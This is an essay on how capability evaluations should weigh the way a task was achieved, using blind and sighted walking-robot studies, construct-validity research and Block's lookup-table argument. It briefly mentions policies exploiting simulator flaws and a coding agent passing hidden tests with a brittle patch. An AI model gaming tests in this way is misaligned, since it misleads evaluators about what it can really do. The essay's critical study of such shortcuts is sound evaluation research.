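# When Capability Evaluations Must Check How a Task Was Achieved, Not Only Whether It Was

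## What a passed test shows

Two robots walk down the same flight of stairs without falling. One uses a camera to locate each step before putting a foot on it. The other has no camera. When a foot lands lower than expected, its legs absorb the jolt and it keeps walking.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers use the results to compare systems and decide what to release, and buyers and regulators read them too. Most of these tests record whether the system succeeded. Both robots on the stairs get the same record, although they did quite different things. A robot much like the second one exists. *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Siekmann, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-legged robot with no sensing of its surroundings that was sent down an outdoor staircase ten times and reached the bottom every time.

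The *outcome* of a test is whether the system met the task's success condition, in this case reaching the bottom upright. The *process* is how the system met it: the information it used, the actions it took and its internal computation. The *competence* is the ability that the test's makers want to measure. If they built the staircase test to find out whether robots can see steps and place their feet accordingly, both robots passed, but at most one has the competence.

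A *shortcut* is a way of passing a test without using the competence being tested. A software agent takes a shortcut when it looks up an answer it should have worked out. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell a story they heard from a colleague and confirmed by email. Some laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats see colour badly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The paper defines a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The wider definition used here leaves open whether a shortcut will fail elsewhere, which is a matter for evidence.

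*Brute robustness* is success gained by withstanding the consequences of lacking the tested competence. It is an unusual shortcut. The rats used another source of information in place of colour vision, but the blind robot has no information about the next step before its foot gets there, so it misjudges the step and withstands the error.

Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. By that standard, the blind robot has the capability to get down ordinary stairs, which is enough for someone who only wants parcels carried to the basement, but it lacks the capability to see them. Much of the disagreement over passed tests is about which X the tester meant to measure.

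### From a score to a claim

Judging ability from a test score requires an inference. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that anyone who reads a benchmark result (a score on a fixed set of tasks) as a measurement of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is, usually without writing it down. They say nearly all published scores rest on the simplest theory in psychological testing, which treats an observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus random error, $\phi = \theta + \epsilon$, where the error averages out to zero. Because the equation has no term for how the robot got down, someone who holds this theory reads ten descents out of ten as high ability, give or take the noise.

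Another theory on their list does have one. Cognitive diagnostic models, which come from educational testing, describe a test-taker by the skills it has or lacks, and give each test item two error rates. The slip probability $s$ is the chance of failing despite having the required skills. The guess probability $g$ is the chance of passing without them, by luck or by a shortcut. Bayes' rule then gives the worth of a single pass:

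$$\frac{P(\text{skill}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no skill}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{no skill})}\times\frac{1-s}{g}$$

A hypothetical example shows how much the conclusion depends on $g$. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a robot uses vision to place its feet. If sighted robots pass a course 90% of the time and blind ones 5% of the time, the last factor is 18, and one pass raises the probability to about 95%. If sighted robots always get down a staircase and blind ones do so 80% of the time, the factor is 1.25, and one pass raises the probability to only about 56%. If blind robots always pass too, the probability stays at 50% however many times the robot passes.

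These models also come in two versions. In one, a test-taker needs every skill on an item's list to pass; in the other, any one of the skills is enough. Stairs fit the second version, because a robot can get down them either by seeing the steps or by having legs that can withstand a drop. A tester who assumes that stairs require sight is using the wrong model of the item, and careful scoring will not correct that error.

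Jo and Wilson's own experiment illustrates how much the choice of theory can change a conclusion. They ran seven open language models on eight tasks and estimated the models' skills under several theories. Under one theory, poor results on a film-recommendation task could only lower the estimate of a model's social reasoning. Another theory added a separate skill for world knowledge, which could explain some of the poor results, and the same answers then gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

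Jo and Wilson also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools for iterating quickly, and that developers don't need a theory of capability for that. They accept this use as legitimate, but reply that it still commits the developer to a view about which variation matters and which is noise. They add that people often reuse scores to make claims about general ability, safety or progress without re-examining the assumptions.

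### Criterion claims and construct claims

How well a test score supports a claim depends on the kind of claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is an abstract quality they can measure only through proxies. In the paper's example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also solve the textbook exercises. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, which on the paper's account also includes common sense and adaptability, because Olympiad results provide little evidence of those qualities.

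"It will get down more staircases like these" is a criterion claim. To support it, an evaluator needs a fair sample of staircases and some assurance that untested ones do not differ in ways that matter. The blind robot's record can provide much of this support, although Siekmann and colleagues found that, in simulation, their controllers failed much more often on slatted stairs. "It can use vision to place its feet" is a construct claim, and the ten descents provide no evidence for it.

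Ten successful descents don't show that the robot with the camera used vision either. A controller can receive images without using them and, if the robot's legs are good enough, score just as well.

A common and more treacherous case lies between these, where the evaluator measures one criterion and makes a claim about another, such as concluding that a robot that passed on stairs will cope with rubble. Salaudeen and colleagues describe two ways to support such a claim. The evaluator can show directly that scores on the measured task predict scores on the other one, or can argue through a construct, in this case the ability to see where to step. On the second argument, getting down the stairs shows that the robot has this ability, and the ability will let it manage the rubble. If the robot used a shortcut, passing no longer shows that it can see where to step. The conclusion may still be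 true, because strong legs might be good for rubble too, but the evaluator no longer has a reason to believe it.

A test is therefore valid or invalid only for a particular claim. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that one validates "only a principle for making inferences". They apply this to GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find that a high score gives fair support to the claim that a system can answer graduate-level questions of that type, but inadequate support to a claim about general reasoning, partly because nobody has shown that the score reflects reasoning more than specialist knowledge and memory.

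### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the competence its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities, such as personality, that they cannot measure directly. A test with low construct validity can still produce repeatable scores, but those scores measure something else or a mixture of things.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks address the problem. The study started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword, and used a language model to discard those that clearly did not qualify. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522 and coded each one for the ability it targeted, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. Of these, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Among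 the papers that defined their target ability, 47.8% used a definition that experts dispute.

The first figure is probably generous, since the reviewers gave credit for modest evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. It also measures what authors wrote, and a benchmark may be sound even if its authors never argued for its validity. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that now matter most.

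Bean and colleagues also remark that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct. They are mainly concerned with memorised answers. In that passage they suggest checking for leaked test questions and keeping a reserve of unpublished ones, but not inspecting the model's working.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) asks researchers to write down a nomological network before they build a test, rather than rely only on a good argument from the benchmark's developers. A nomological network, in Cronbach and Meehl's term, is a set of predictions about how an ability relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. For reasoning, it might state that scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers then build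 benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, combine them into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether the predicted correlations appear. If they do not, either the benchmark or the theory is at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

A network for "uses vision to place its feet" might include the predictions that robots which do well on stairs also do well on stepping stones, where a misplaced foot has nothing to land on, and that stair scores have little to do with how large a drop a robot's legs can survive. Both predictions would fail if many blind robots with strong legs could pass the stair test.

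Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct really exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and because researchers who study the insides of networks have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the other approach, which is to judge whether the evidence justifies each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that it offers too little help in working out what the construct is.

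The case against Borsboom's view is persuasive for reasoning or morality, but much less so for a robot climbing stairs. The claim that the robot uses vision to place its feet implies that what the camera picks up affects where the feet go, and an engineer can begin to test that by covering the lens. Demanding causal evidence becomes more reasonable as the competence gets narrower.

Recent attempts to check whether real benchmarks relate to one another as predicted have had mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks of either kind did with one another. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, contains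 items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to know. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and model rankings on BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the general ability that raises a strong model's scores on many tests at once, and that this may partly explain why the benchmarks did not separate reasoning from knowledge.

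Different checks can also give conflicting results for the same tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a leaderboard. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work. These four did not form a separate group under the statistical rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Yet a summary of the other benchmarks along several dimensions predicted scores on a held-out professional benchmark slightly better than a single average did, although this advantage reversed when Zhu switched from linear to tree-based prediction methods. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims validity for a benchmark name the check it passed.

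All these checks concern how a test behaves across many systems, so they don't explain an individual pass. In a trial of a hundred robots, a staircase might separate those that can see from those that can't quite well, but the next robot to reach the bottom could still be a blind one with unusually good legs.

### Three views

Evaluators disagree about what to do in that position. Their answers depend on whether they think the method behind a success predicts success elsewhere, and whether they think an evaluator can find out which method a system used. Some would score only outcomes. Others would redesign the tasks so that only a system with the competence being tested can pass. Still others would examine how each pass came about, by reading the record of the run, altering the system's inputs or looking inside the system.

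## Walking robots with and without sight

Legged robots are a good test case for these views because engineers have trained controllers with and without sight and run them on the same terrain.

A walking robot's controller is usually a *policy*, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands dozens or hundreds of times a second. *Proprioception* is the robot's sensing of its own joints, orientation and motion. *Exteroception* is its sensing of its surroundings before touching them, using a camera or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A *blind policy* uses only proprioception, while a *perceptive policy* uses both.

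### How engineers train the controllers

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. It is looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A typical reward for walking gives points for moving in the commanded direction and deducts them for large motor forces, jerky motion and knocks to the body or shins.

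The learning takes place in a physics simulator because the method needs far more attempts than a real robot could make in a reasonable time, and many of the early ones are random actions that end in falls, collisions and joints forced past their limits (Sanghvi, 2022, *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion*). However, a policy may come to depend on details of the simulator's physics and then fail on a real robot. Engineers reduce this risk by varying the simulated physics. Siekmann and colleagues, for instance, randomised friction, joint damping, body masses and sensor errors.

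They also vary the ground. Siekmann and colleagues generated a new staircase for each attempt, with one to eight steps between 10 and 21 cm high, and made neighbouring steps differ by up to a centimetre or so to keep the policy from relying on perfectly regular stairs. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) adjusted the difficulty during training, favouring terrain that the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time.

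Reward alone may not be enough to teach a blind policy to cross rough ground. When Lee and colleagues tried it, the resulting policy could not manage a slope or a single step. They therefore trained in two stages. First a *teacher* policy learned by reinforcement, using information that only a simulator can supply: the exact height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, and the forces at each contact. Then a *student* policy, with proprioception only, learned to imitate the teacher. The student controlled the simulated robot, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken at each moment, and the training program adjusted the student to reduce

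$$\mathcal{L}=(\bar a_t-a_t)^2+(\bar l_t-l_t)^2$$

Here $\bar a_t$ is the teacher's action and $a_t$ is the student's. $\bar l_t$ is a short list of numbers that summarizes what the teacher knows about the terrain and contacts, and $l_t$ is the student's version, computed from its recent joint and body readings. The second term therefore trains the student to infer the terrain from those readings. Students trained without that term did about as well on slopes but worse on steps.

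Siekmann and colleagues' two-legged robot learned to walk on stairs directly from reward, without a teacher, so the two-stage method is helpful but not necessary.

Perceptive policies often come from the same two-stage method, but the student also receives some form of sight. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the student receives ground heights with errors like those real sensors make. In 10% of training episodes, the errors are so large that the heights are useless. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the student receives images from a simulated depth camera, which records the distance to whatever is in front of it. The teacher receives plain terrain heights instead, because generating images slows the simulation about tenfold.

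None of these rewards gives points for looking at a step. A policy scores by moving briskly and smoothly without falling, and training strengthens whatever behaviour achieves that. For example, some of the simulated stairs that Miki and colleagues used had risers (the upright faces between steps) that were not quite vertical. The policy exploited the slight slope and then did poorly on real stairs, so the team rebuilt the simulated stairs out of boxes.

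### Touch in place of sight

Lee and colleagues trained their blind policy only on simulated rigid hills, steps and stairs, but the four-legged robot ANYmal used it to walk through mud, snow, rubble, running water and thick vegetation. In a forest, the policy never failed, while an older hand-designed controller failed often. On moss, the new controller averaged 0.45 metres per second and the old one 0.20, excluding the times the old one fell. The blind policy also controlled two robots without a failure through four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence agency's contest for robots that explore underground spaces. In one mission, a robot went down a steep staircase with 18 cm steps.

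A robot with no view of the ground manages this partly by reacting to collisions. On flat ground the robot lifted its front feet about 13 cm, which is too low for a 16.8 cm step. When a foot caught on the step, the robot raised that foot higher on the next swing, to as much as 22.5 cm. Nobody had programmed this reflex. It also worked when the obstacle hit the middle of the shin, which a hand-written rule triggered by foot contact would have missed.

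The policy also uses past contacts. Lee and colleagues trained versions with different lengths of memory, from a fiftieth of a second to two seconds, and tested each a hundred times in simulation. Memory length made little difference on even slopes but a great deal on steps, where the policies with short memories failed most often when the hind legs reached the step. A policy with a longer memory could use earlier contacts at the front feet to lift the hind feet higher.

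To find out what the policy had inferred about the ground, the researchers froze the policy and trained a second network, a *decoder*, to estimate the terrain from its internal state. When the left front foot struck a step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height ahead rose, and so did its uncertainty. The researchers also measured how strongly the commanded foot height depended on each past sensor reading. More than a second after the collision, the command still depended on the joint readings from the moment of impact.

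A decoder can show that a network holds some information without showing that the network acts on it. Together, the memory experiment and the sensitivity measurements provide good evidence that the robot builds up a picture of the terrain by touch and adjusts its walking accordingly. But it can't detect a danger before touching it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to, and that even on safer ground it has to walk rather cautiously.

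Blind walking is harder on two legs than on four. A four-legged robot can stop and stand still, but Cassie, the human-sized biped that Siekmann and colleagues used, has to keep moving its feet to stay upright. On the outdoor staircase, Cassie succeeded in all ten descents and eight of ten climbs. This is weak evidence that descending is easier, because if the two were equally hard, both falls would still happen on the way up about a quarter of the time. The simulations give better evidence: policies trained only on flat ground could sometimes get down stairs but were almost unable to climb them.

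The same simulations confirmed the importance of memory. Siekmann and colleagues compared groups of five policies over 150 attempts on five-step flights. The policies without memory never learned an effective way to handle stairs, even though they had trained on stairs. The successful policies failed more often when they went slowly or very fast, perhaps because at slow speeds they lacked the momentum to get past a badly placed foot.

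Training on stairs changed how the robot walked everywhere. It lifted its feet higher and brought them down more steeply, so that a foot moved forward only 14 cm while it was low enough to hit a riser. Siekmann and colleagues suspect that this keeps the robot from stubbing its toe and tripping. The habit uses energy even where there are no stairs. They measured it by the cost of transport,

$$\text{CoT}=\frac{E}{Mgd}$$

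the energy $E$ that the motors use, divided by the robot's weight $Mg$ and the distance $d$ it travels. On flat ground at one metre per second, the stair-trained policies averaged 0.46 and the policies trained on flat ground 0.38. Another group trained on stairs with one extra input, a signal that was on when stairs were within a metre and off otherwise. With the signal off, their cost fell to 0.39. A single yes-or-no fact about the surroundings was enough to remove nearly all of the extra cost.

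The policies tended to trip when climbing slatted stairs, which have no risers, even when Siekmann and colleagues included such stairs in the training. They concluded that the strategy relies on bumping against a solid riser. Not all blind robots have this limitation. *CTBC* (2025) describes a two-legged robot with wheels for feet and no cameras or lidar that climbs a series of 20 cm steps with open gaps between them. It starts to lift a wheel when the wheel hits the edge of a tread, so it doesn't need a riser.

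### Adding a camera

The studies by Lee and by Siekmann and their colleagues show how much a blind robot can do, but they don't compare it with a sighted one. Agarwal and colleagues made that comparison on the A1, a small four-legged robot with one depth camera in front. They trained a second policy the same way and with the same amount of experience, but replaced all its terrain readings with zeros. The second policy is a *blind baseline*, a system that evaluators run without the information a test is supposed to require, to see how often it passes anyway.

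Both policies got down the stairs every time. The blind policy had learned to fall onto each step and then steady itself, and the impacts were hard enough that the robot's rear right hip came off during the trials. The training reward included penalties meant to prevent hardware damage, but they evidently weren't enough to rule out this way of descending.

The two policies performed very differently on the other tests. The blind policy climbed a few steps but never reached the top of the staircase, while the sighted one always did. Agarwal and colleagues also built a course out of tables and stools, with gaps of up to 26 cm and separate surfaces to use as stepping stones. The sighted policy crossed every gap and succeeded on 94% of its stepping-stone attempts. The blind policy scored zero on both and fell at the first gap it met.

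The blind A1's score of zero on the way up has a lot to do with how small the robot is relative to the steps. The A1 stands 40 cm tall, compared with 70 cm for ANYmal. A step that a larger robot can get over by lifting its foot again may be too high for the A1 unless it prepares in advance. The sighted A1 swung its legs out sideways to clear steps that came nearly up to its hips. Agarwal and colleagues say that other blind robots climb stairs and that theirs had a harder task.

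The sighted robot did not rely on sight alone either. Its camera points forwards, so the policy has to use earlier images to place the hind feet, and the robot sometimes missed a step and recovered. Some of its successful runs therefore depended partly on the same kind of robustness that got the blind robot down the stairs.

Miki and colleagues set out to combine the two abilities in one policy for ANYmal, and compared it with Lee and colleagues' blind controller. They placed wooden steps of different heights in front of the robot and gave each controller ten attempts per height. The blind controller's success rate began to drop at 20 cm, as its front legs got stuck and its hind legs often failed to follow. The perceptive controller reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high. It raised its feet before touching the step and leaned forward so its hind legs could swing over.

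The researchers also tested the robot with each controller on a course of platforms, stairs and piled blocks. With the perceptive controller, it followed the path smoothly without help. With the blind one, it got stuck on all three kinds of obstacle, and the researchers had to lift and push it to keep it going. The steps were 17 cm high, close to the 18 cm steps that a robot with the same blind controller had descended in the underground contest, but this time the robot had to keep to a set path over one obstacle after another.

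The perceptive robot was also faster. On flat ground it walked at 1.2 metres per second and turned at 3 radians per second, while the blind robot reached 0.6 metres per second and 0.6 radians per second. Sight may not explain the whole difference, because Lee and colleagues' reward stopped rising at those speeds, so their controller earned nothing extra in training for going faster. The results at a 20 cm step are more informative, because the perceptive robot barely slowed there and the blind one could not get past, but the two controllers had trained on different terrain with different rewards. Agarwal and colleagues' blind baseline isolates the effect of sight better, since it differs from their sighted policy in little else.

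Inside Miki and colleagues' controller, a network keeps a running estimate of the robot's situation, which they call a belief state. At each moment it computes

$$b_t=g(b'_t)+\alpha\odot l^{e}_t$$

where $b'_t$ summarises recent readings of every kind, $g$ is a small network, and $l^{e}_t$ holds what the latest terrain heights contribute. The factor $\alpha$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each item in $l^e_t$, and $\odot$ means multiplying item by item. When the heights seem reliable, $\alpha$ can let them through, and when they don't, it can shut them out and leave the estimate to depend mostly on touch. The network learns how to set $\alpha$ during training. A decoder then turns the belief state back into a picture of the ground, and Miki and colleagues displayed it next to the heights coming from the sensors.

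They used the display to watch what happened when the sensors were wrong. A block of foam looked solid, so the robot prepared to step on it, and its foot sank. The decoded height dropped on contact and stayed low after the foot had left the foam. The sensors missed a block of clear acrylic, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until it hit the block, and the decoded height then rose. On a slippery platform, the robot's feet slid, which disrupted its tracking of its own position and corrupted its terrain map. The controller relied on proprioception until the map had settled.

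Finally, they covered the sensors, so the controller received random noise instead of terrain heights, and commanded the robot to go up and down two steps. With the sensors uncovered, it had climbed without touching a riser and stepped down softly. This time it hit the first riser, revised its estimate of the ground, changed its gait and climbed the stairs. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but it kept its balance.

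The robot completed the stairs in both conditions, but a record of its foot contacts would show the difference at the first step.

### Why gaps separate the policies better than stairs

These results suggest that ordinary stairs are a poor test of sight, especially on the way down, and that gaps and stepping stones are a much better one, because missteps have different consequences on each. A foot that misses the edge of a step on the way down soon lands on the step below with a jolt. When a foot bumps into a riser, the robot can detect that there is something to climb. At a gap, there may be nothing within reach to land on, so the robot detects its mistake only as it starts to fall.

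Based on Agarwal and colleagues' figures, the guess probability $g$ in the formula for the worth of a pass is close to 1 for going down the stairs and close to 0 for crossing the gaps, so a single gap crossing is strong evidence of sight. However, these values come from one blind policy on one small robot, and a better blind policy would raise $g$ on some of the tests.

Training also makes a difference. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (Van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei, 2023) compared a blind and a perceptive policy on a simulated Cassie, with a hundred runs of each test. Going down a flight of ten steps, the perceptive policy succeeded nearly every time with steps of up to 16 cm, while the blind one started to fail at 12 cm. Stairs therefore distinguished these two policies, although the real Cassie had managed an ordinary outdoor staircase under a blind policy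 from another laboratory.

Van Marum and colleagues also sent both policies towards a trench half a metre deep, and the blind one did better. The perceptive policy tried to step down into the trench. The researchers suggest this happened because the training terrain had contained nothing dangerous, so the policy could perceive the trench but had never had a reason to learn to avoid it. An evaluator who used the trench as a test of sight would have ranked the blind policy higher.

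| Study | Test | Blind policy | Perceptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siekmann and colleagues, real biped | Outdoor stairs, down | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
| Siekmann and colleagues, real biped | Outdoor stairs, up | 8 of 10 | Not tested |
| Agarwal and colleagues, small real quadruped | Stairs, down | 100% | 100% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, small real quadruped | Stairs, up | 0% | 100% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, small real quadruped | Gaps up to 26 cm | 0% | 100% |
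| Agarwal and colleagues, small real quadruped | Stepping stones | 0% | 94% |
| Miki and colleagues, larger real quadruped | Single step, up | Success drops at 20 cm | Reliable to 30.5 cm |
| Van Marum and colleagues, simulated biped | Ten steps, down | Failures begin at 12 cm | Near 100% to 16 cm |
| Van Marum and colleagues, simulated biped | Trench | Better | Worse |

Miki and colleagues' perceptive robot can also fail near a narrow cliff or a stepping stone, where its sensors may not detect what lies beyond the edge. The controller then acts as if the ground continues, and the robot may step off and fall. So although success on gaps and stepping stones is good evidence that a robot uses sight, failure there is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

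*Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion* (2026) summarizes the field this way: blind policies already cope with uneven ground and simple obstacles, and sight becomes important when a robot has to anticipate a hazard before contact. Stairs can still be hard for a blind policy. In *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one succeeded only about 52% of the time, worse than policies given information about the stairs.

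Robots with sight have become very reliable on the tests that defeated the blind A1. *STEP* (2026) reports 100 trials on a humanoid robot with a depth camera. The robot completed all 20 attempts at stepping stones, all 20 on stairs with 20 cm steps, and 18 of 20 at a 70 cm gap. It also completed all 20 trials of walking backwards up and down stairs with 15 cm steps, with no view of the steps behind it.

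Some designs make it especially hard to tell from a pass how much the camera contributed. In *No More Blind Spots*, Gadde, Dugar and colleagues (2025) leave a trained blind policy unchanged and add a second network that receives images from four depth cameras. This network adds a correction to each of the blind policy's commands. They note that the correction can be close to zero on moderate terrain, because the blind policy is good enough there.

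### What the blind robots can do

Blind robots rely on memory as well as strong legs. In the experiments by Lee and by Siekmann and their colleagues, policies with poor memories failed at steps that policies with better memories handled, even though they had the same bodies. A controller that only withstood impacts would gain little from a record of earlier ones.

On the first stair, a blind robot has had no contact to learn from, so it misjudges the step and absorbs the error. After that, the height of one step is a good guide to the next, because stairs are fairly regular. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human stair climbing in which a short-term memory of the steps also helps people place their feet after the first contact. The paper's blind policy, trained to retain this kind of terrain information, reached terrain about 15% harder than the best earlier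 blind method tested.

Agarwal and colleagues' simulations also point to skill. On simulated stairs, their blind policy travelled 16.6 metres on average before the run ended, compared with 31.2 and 42.4 metres for two versions of the sighted policy. Another policy, which received a terrain map with large errors, travelled only 6.7 metres. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the blind policy did better than this one because it had learned to locate the stairs by touch, while the policy with the faulty map had not. The blind policy still bumped into the stairs so often that they considered it impractical for a real robot.

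So "brute" in *brute robustness* describes only what a robot lacks. A blind robot that has to withstand hitting risers and landing hard may also be very good at inferring the shape of the ground from those impacts. The balance between the two abilities varies from one descent to another. The A1 that fell from step to step seems to have relied mainly on withstanding the impacts, while the ANYmal that raised its hind feet after its front feet had met a step was using what it had learned from that contact.

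Inferring terrain by touch is also worth testing for its own sake. Depth sensors misread snow, water and dense vegetation, so a buyer who wants a robot for such places needs to know how well it walks when its terrain map is wrong. For that buyer, a dry staircase in good light would again be a poor test, because a robot could pass it by sight without being able to infer terrain by touch.

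## The case for scoring results alone

A buyer who wants a robot for snowy ground could send it across a snowy hillside a few hundred times and count the falls, without examining how it walks. People who would score only outcomes think evaluators should always work this way, choosing the results that matter, testing for them under realistic conditions, and leaving the method to the engineers.

### What users want

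Most users want the task done, and a method that looks crude may be better engineering. A blind controller can't be misled by a muddy lens or a faulty terrain map. In Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, the blind policy travelled more than twice as far as a policy whose terrain map contained large errors. An evaluator who gave marks for using terrain information would have preferred the worse controller.

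Some people who want evaluators to look at process accept part of this argument. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue that when an AI system acts over many steps, using tools or dealing with people, evaluators should judge the whole record of the run. But they call task success "indispensable" when the claim is only that the system completes the task. They would keep the simpler test where a fixed question and a final answer contain the relevant evidence, because that test is cheaper and easier to reproduce.

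The obvious objection to scoring results alone is that users rarely want only the task done. The blind A1 reached the bottom of the stairs every time, but it damaged a leg doing so. Xuan and colleagues give a software example in which two coding agents pass the same hidden tests, one by diagnosing the fault and making a small local edit, the other with a brittle patch. Both get the same score, but the second agent's code will be much harder to maintain.

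A defender of outcome scoring can reply that these are results too. An evaluator can add "no broken parts" or "no damaged files" to the success condition without knowing how the system works. Siekmann and colleagues measured the extra energy that their stair-trained policies used on flat ground, and a buyer could compare robots on that figure without knowing that a higher step caused it. A stricter success condition could also rule out many of the bad processes that Xuan and colleagues list, such as corrupting stored data or ignoring a user's constraints.

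This reply works if somebody thought of the harm in advance and the harm appears during the test. The second condition is hard to meet when the harm is rare. Suppose hard landings break a hip once in every 200 descents. Ten descents would show no break about 95% of the time, since $0.995^{10}\approx 0.95$. The evaluator would need about 600 descents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one broken hip. A force sensor in the leg would register the hard landings on the first descent, although the evaluator would still need some reason to think that landings of that force break hips.

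### Human habits in process standards

An evaluator who grades methods needs a standard for what makes a method good, and the most readily available standard is usually how people do the task. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against using that standard uncritically. They define *anthropocentric bias* roughly as judging language models by human standards without good reason, and refusing to consider that a model's way of doing a task might be a real ability even if it differs from ours.

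One of the two forms they identify is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution must lack generality, however well it performs. In their example, a model that has memorised a giant table of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a sum missing from the table, but a model that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no human adds that way.

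The other form, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a model which fails a test lacks the ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

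*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that evaluators sometimes hold models to standards that people would not meet either. It also describes the opposite mistake of seeing human-like tendencies in a model's output too readily.

This is a good argument against grading a method by its resemblance to ours, but a weaker one for ignoring methods. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by whether the model has learned a robust, general strategy, even if it differs from a human's. To find out, they recommend combining behavioural experiments with studies of the model's internal workings.

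A related objection is that process scores are subjective. As Xuan and colleagues present it, everyone can see what task success means, while scores for communication or risk depend on contestable views about good method and may make those views look more objective than they are. They reply that every metric involves choices, and that scoring only success means choosing to treat all successful runs as equivalent for the claim in question. They recommend reporting outcome, process and risk separately and, where possible, basing process scores on things others can check, such as broken constraints, failed tool calls, or recovery from a fault the evaluator introduced.

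The answer deals with only half of the complaint. Counting tool calls makes the measurement objective, but evaluators can still disagree about whether forty calls is too many, since an agent that double-checks its work makes more calls than a careless one. Counting broken constraints is easier to defend because the user chose the constraints.

### The machine that looks up every reply

Outcome scoring also faces a much older objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who was just as opposed to human chauvinism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he defended *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This view implies that two systems could behave identically in every situation, actual or possible, even though only one of them is intelligent.

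In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block argued against a refined version, after first repairing the test's weaknesses on his opponents' behalf. Human judges are gullible, so he replaced the judge's verdict with an assumed definition of a "sensible" reply. A machine might also pass by luck, so he required it to be disposed to reply sensibly to anything the questioner might have typed. The refined test defines conversational intelligence as the disposition, or in a later version the capacity, to reply sensibly to whatever the questioner types.

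Then he described a machine that meets the definition. Its memory holds every sensible conversation that could fit into the length of the test. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence from it. When the questioner responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would pass any conversation test of that length, yet it only searches a list. Block concluded that it has no intelligence, and that behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a machine is intelligent.

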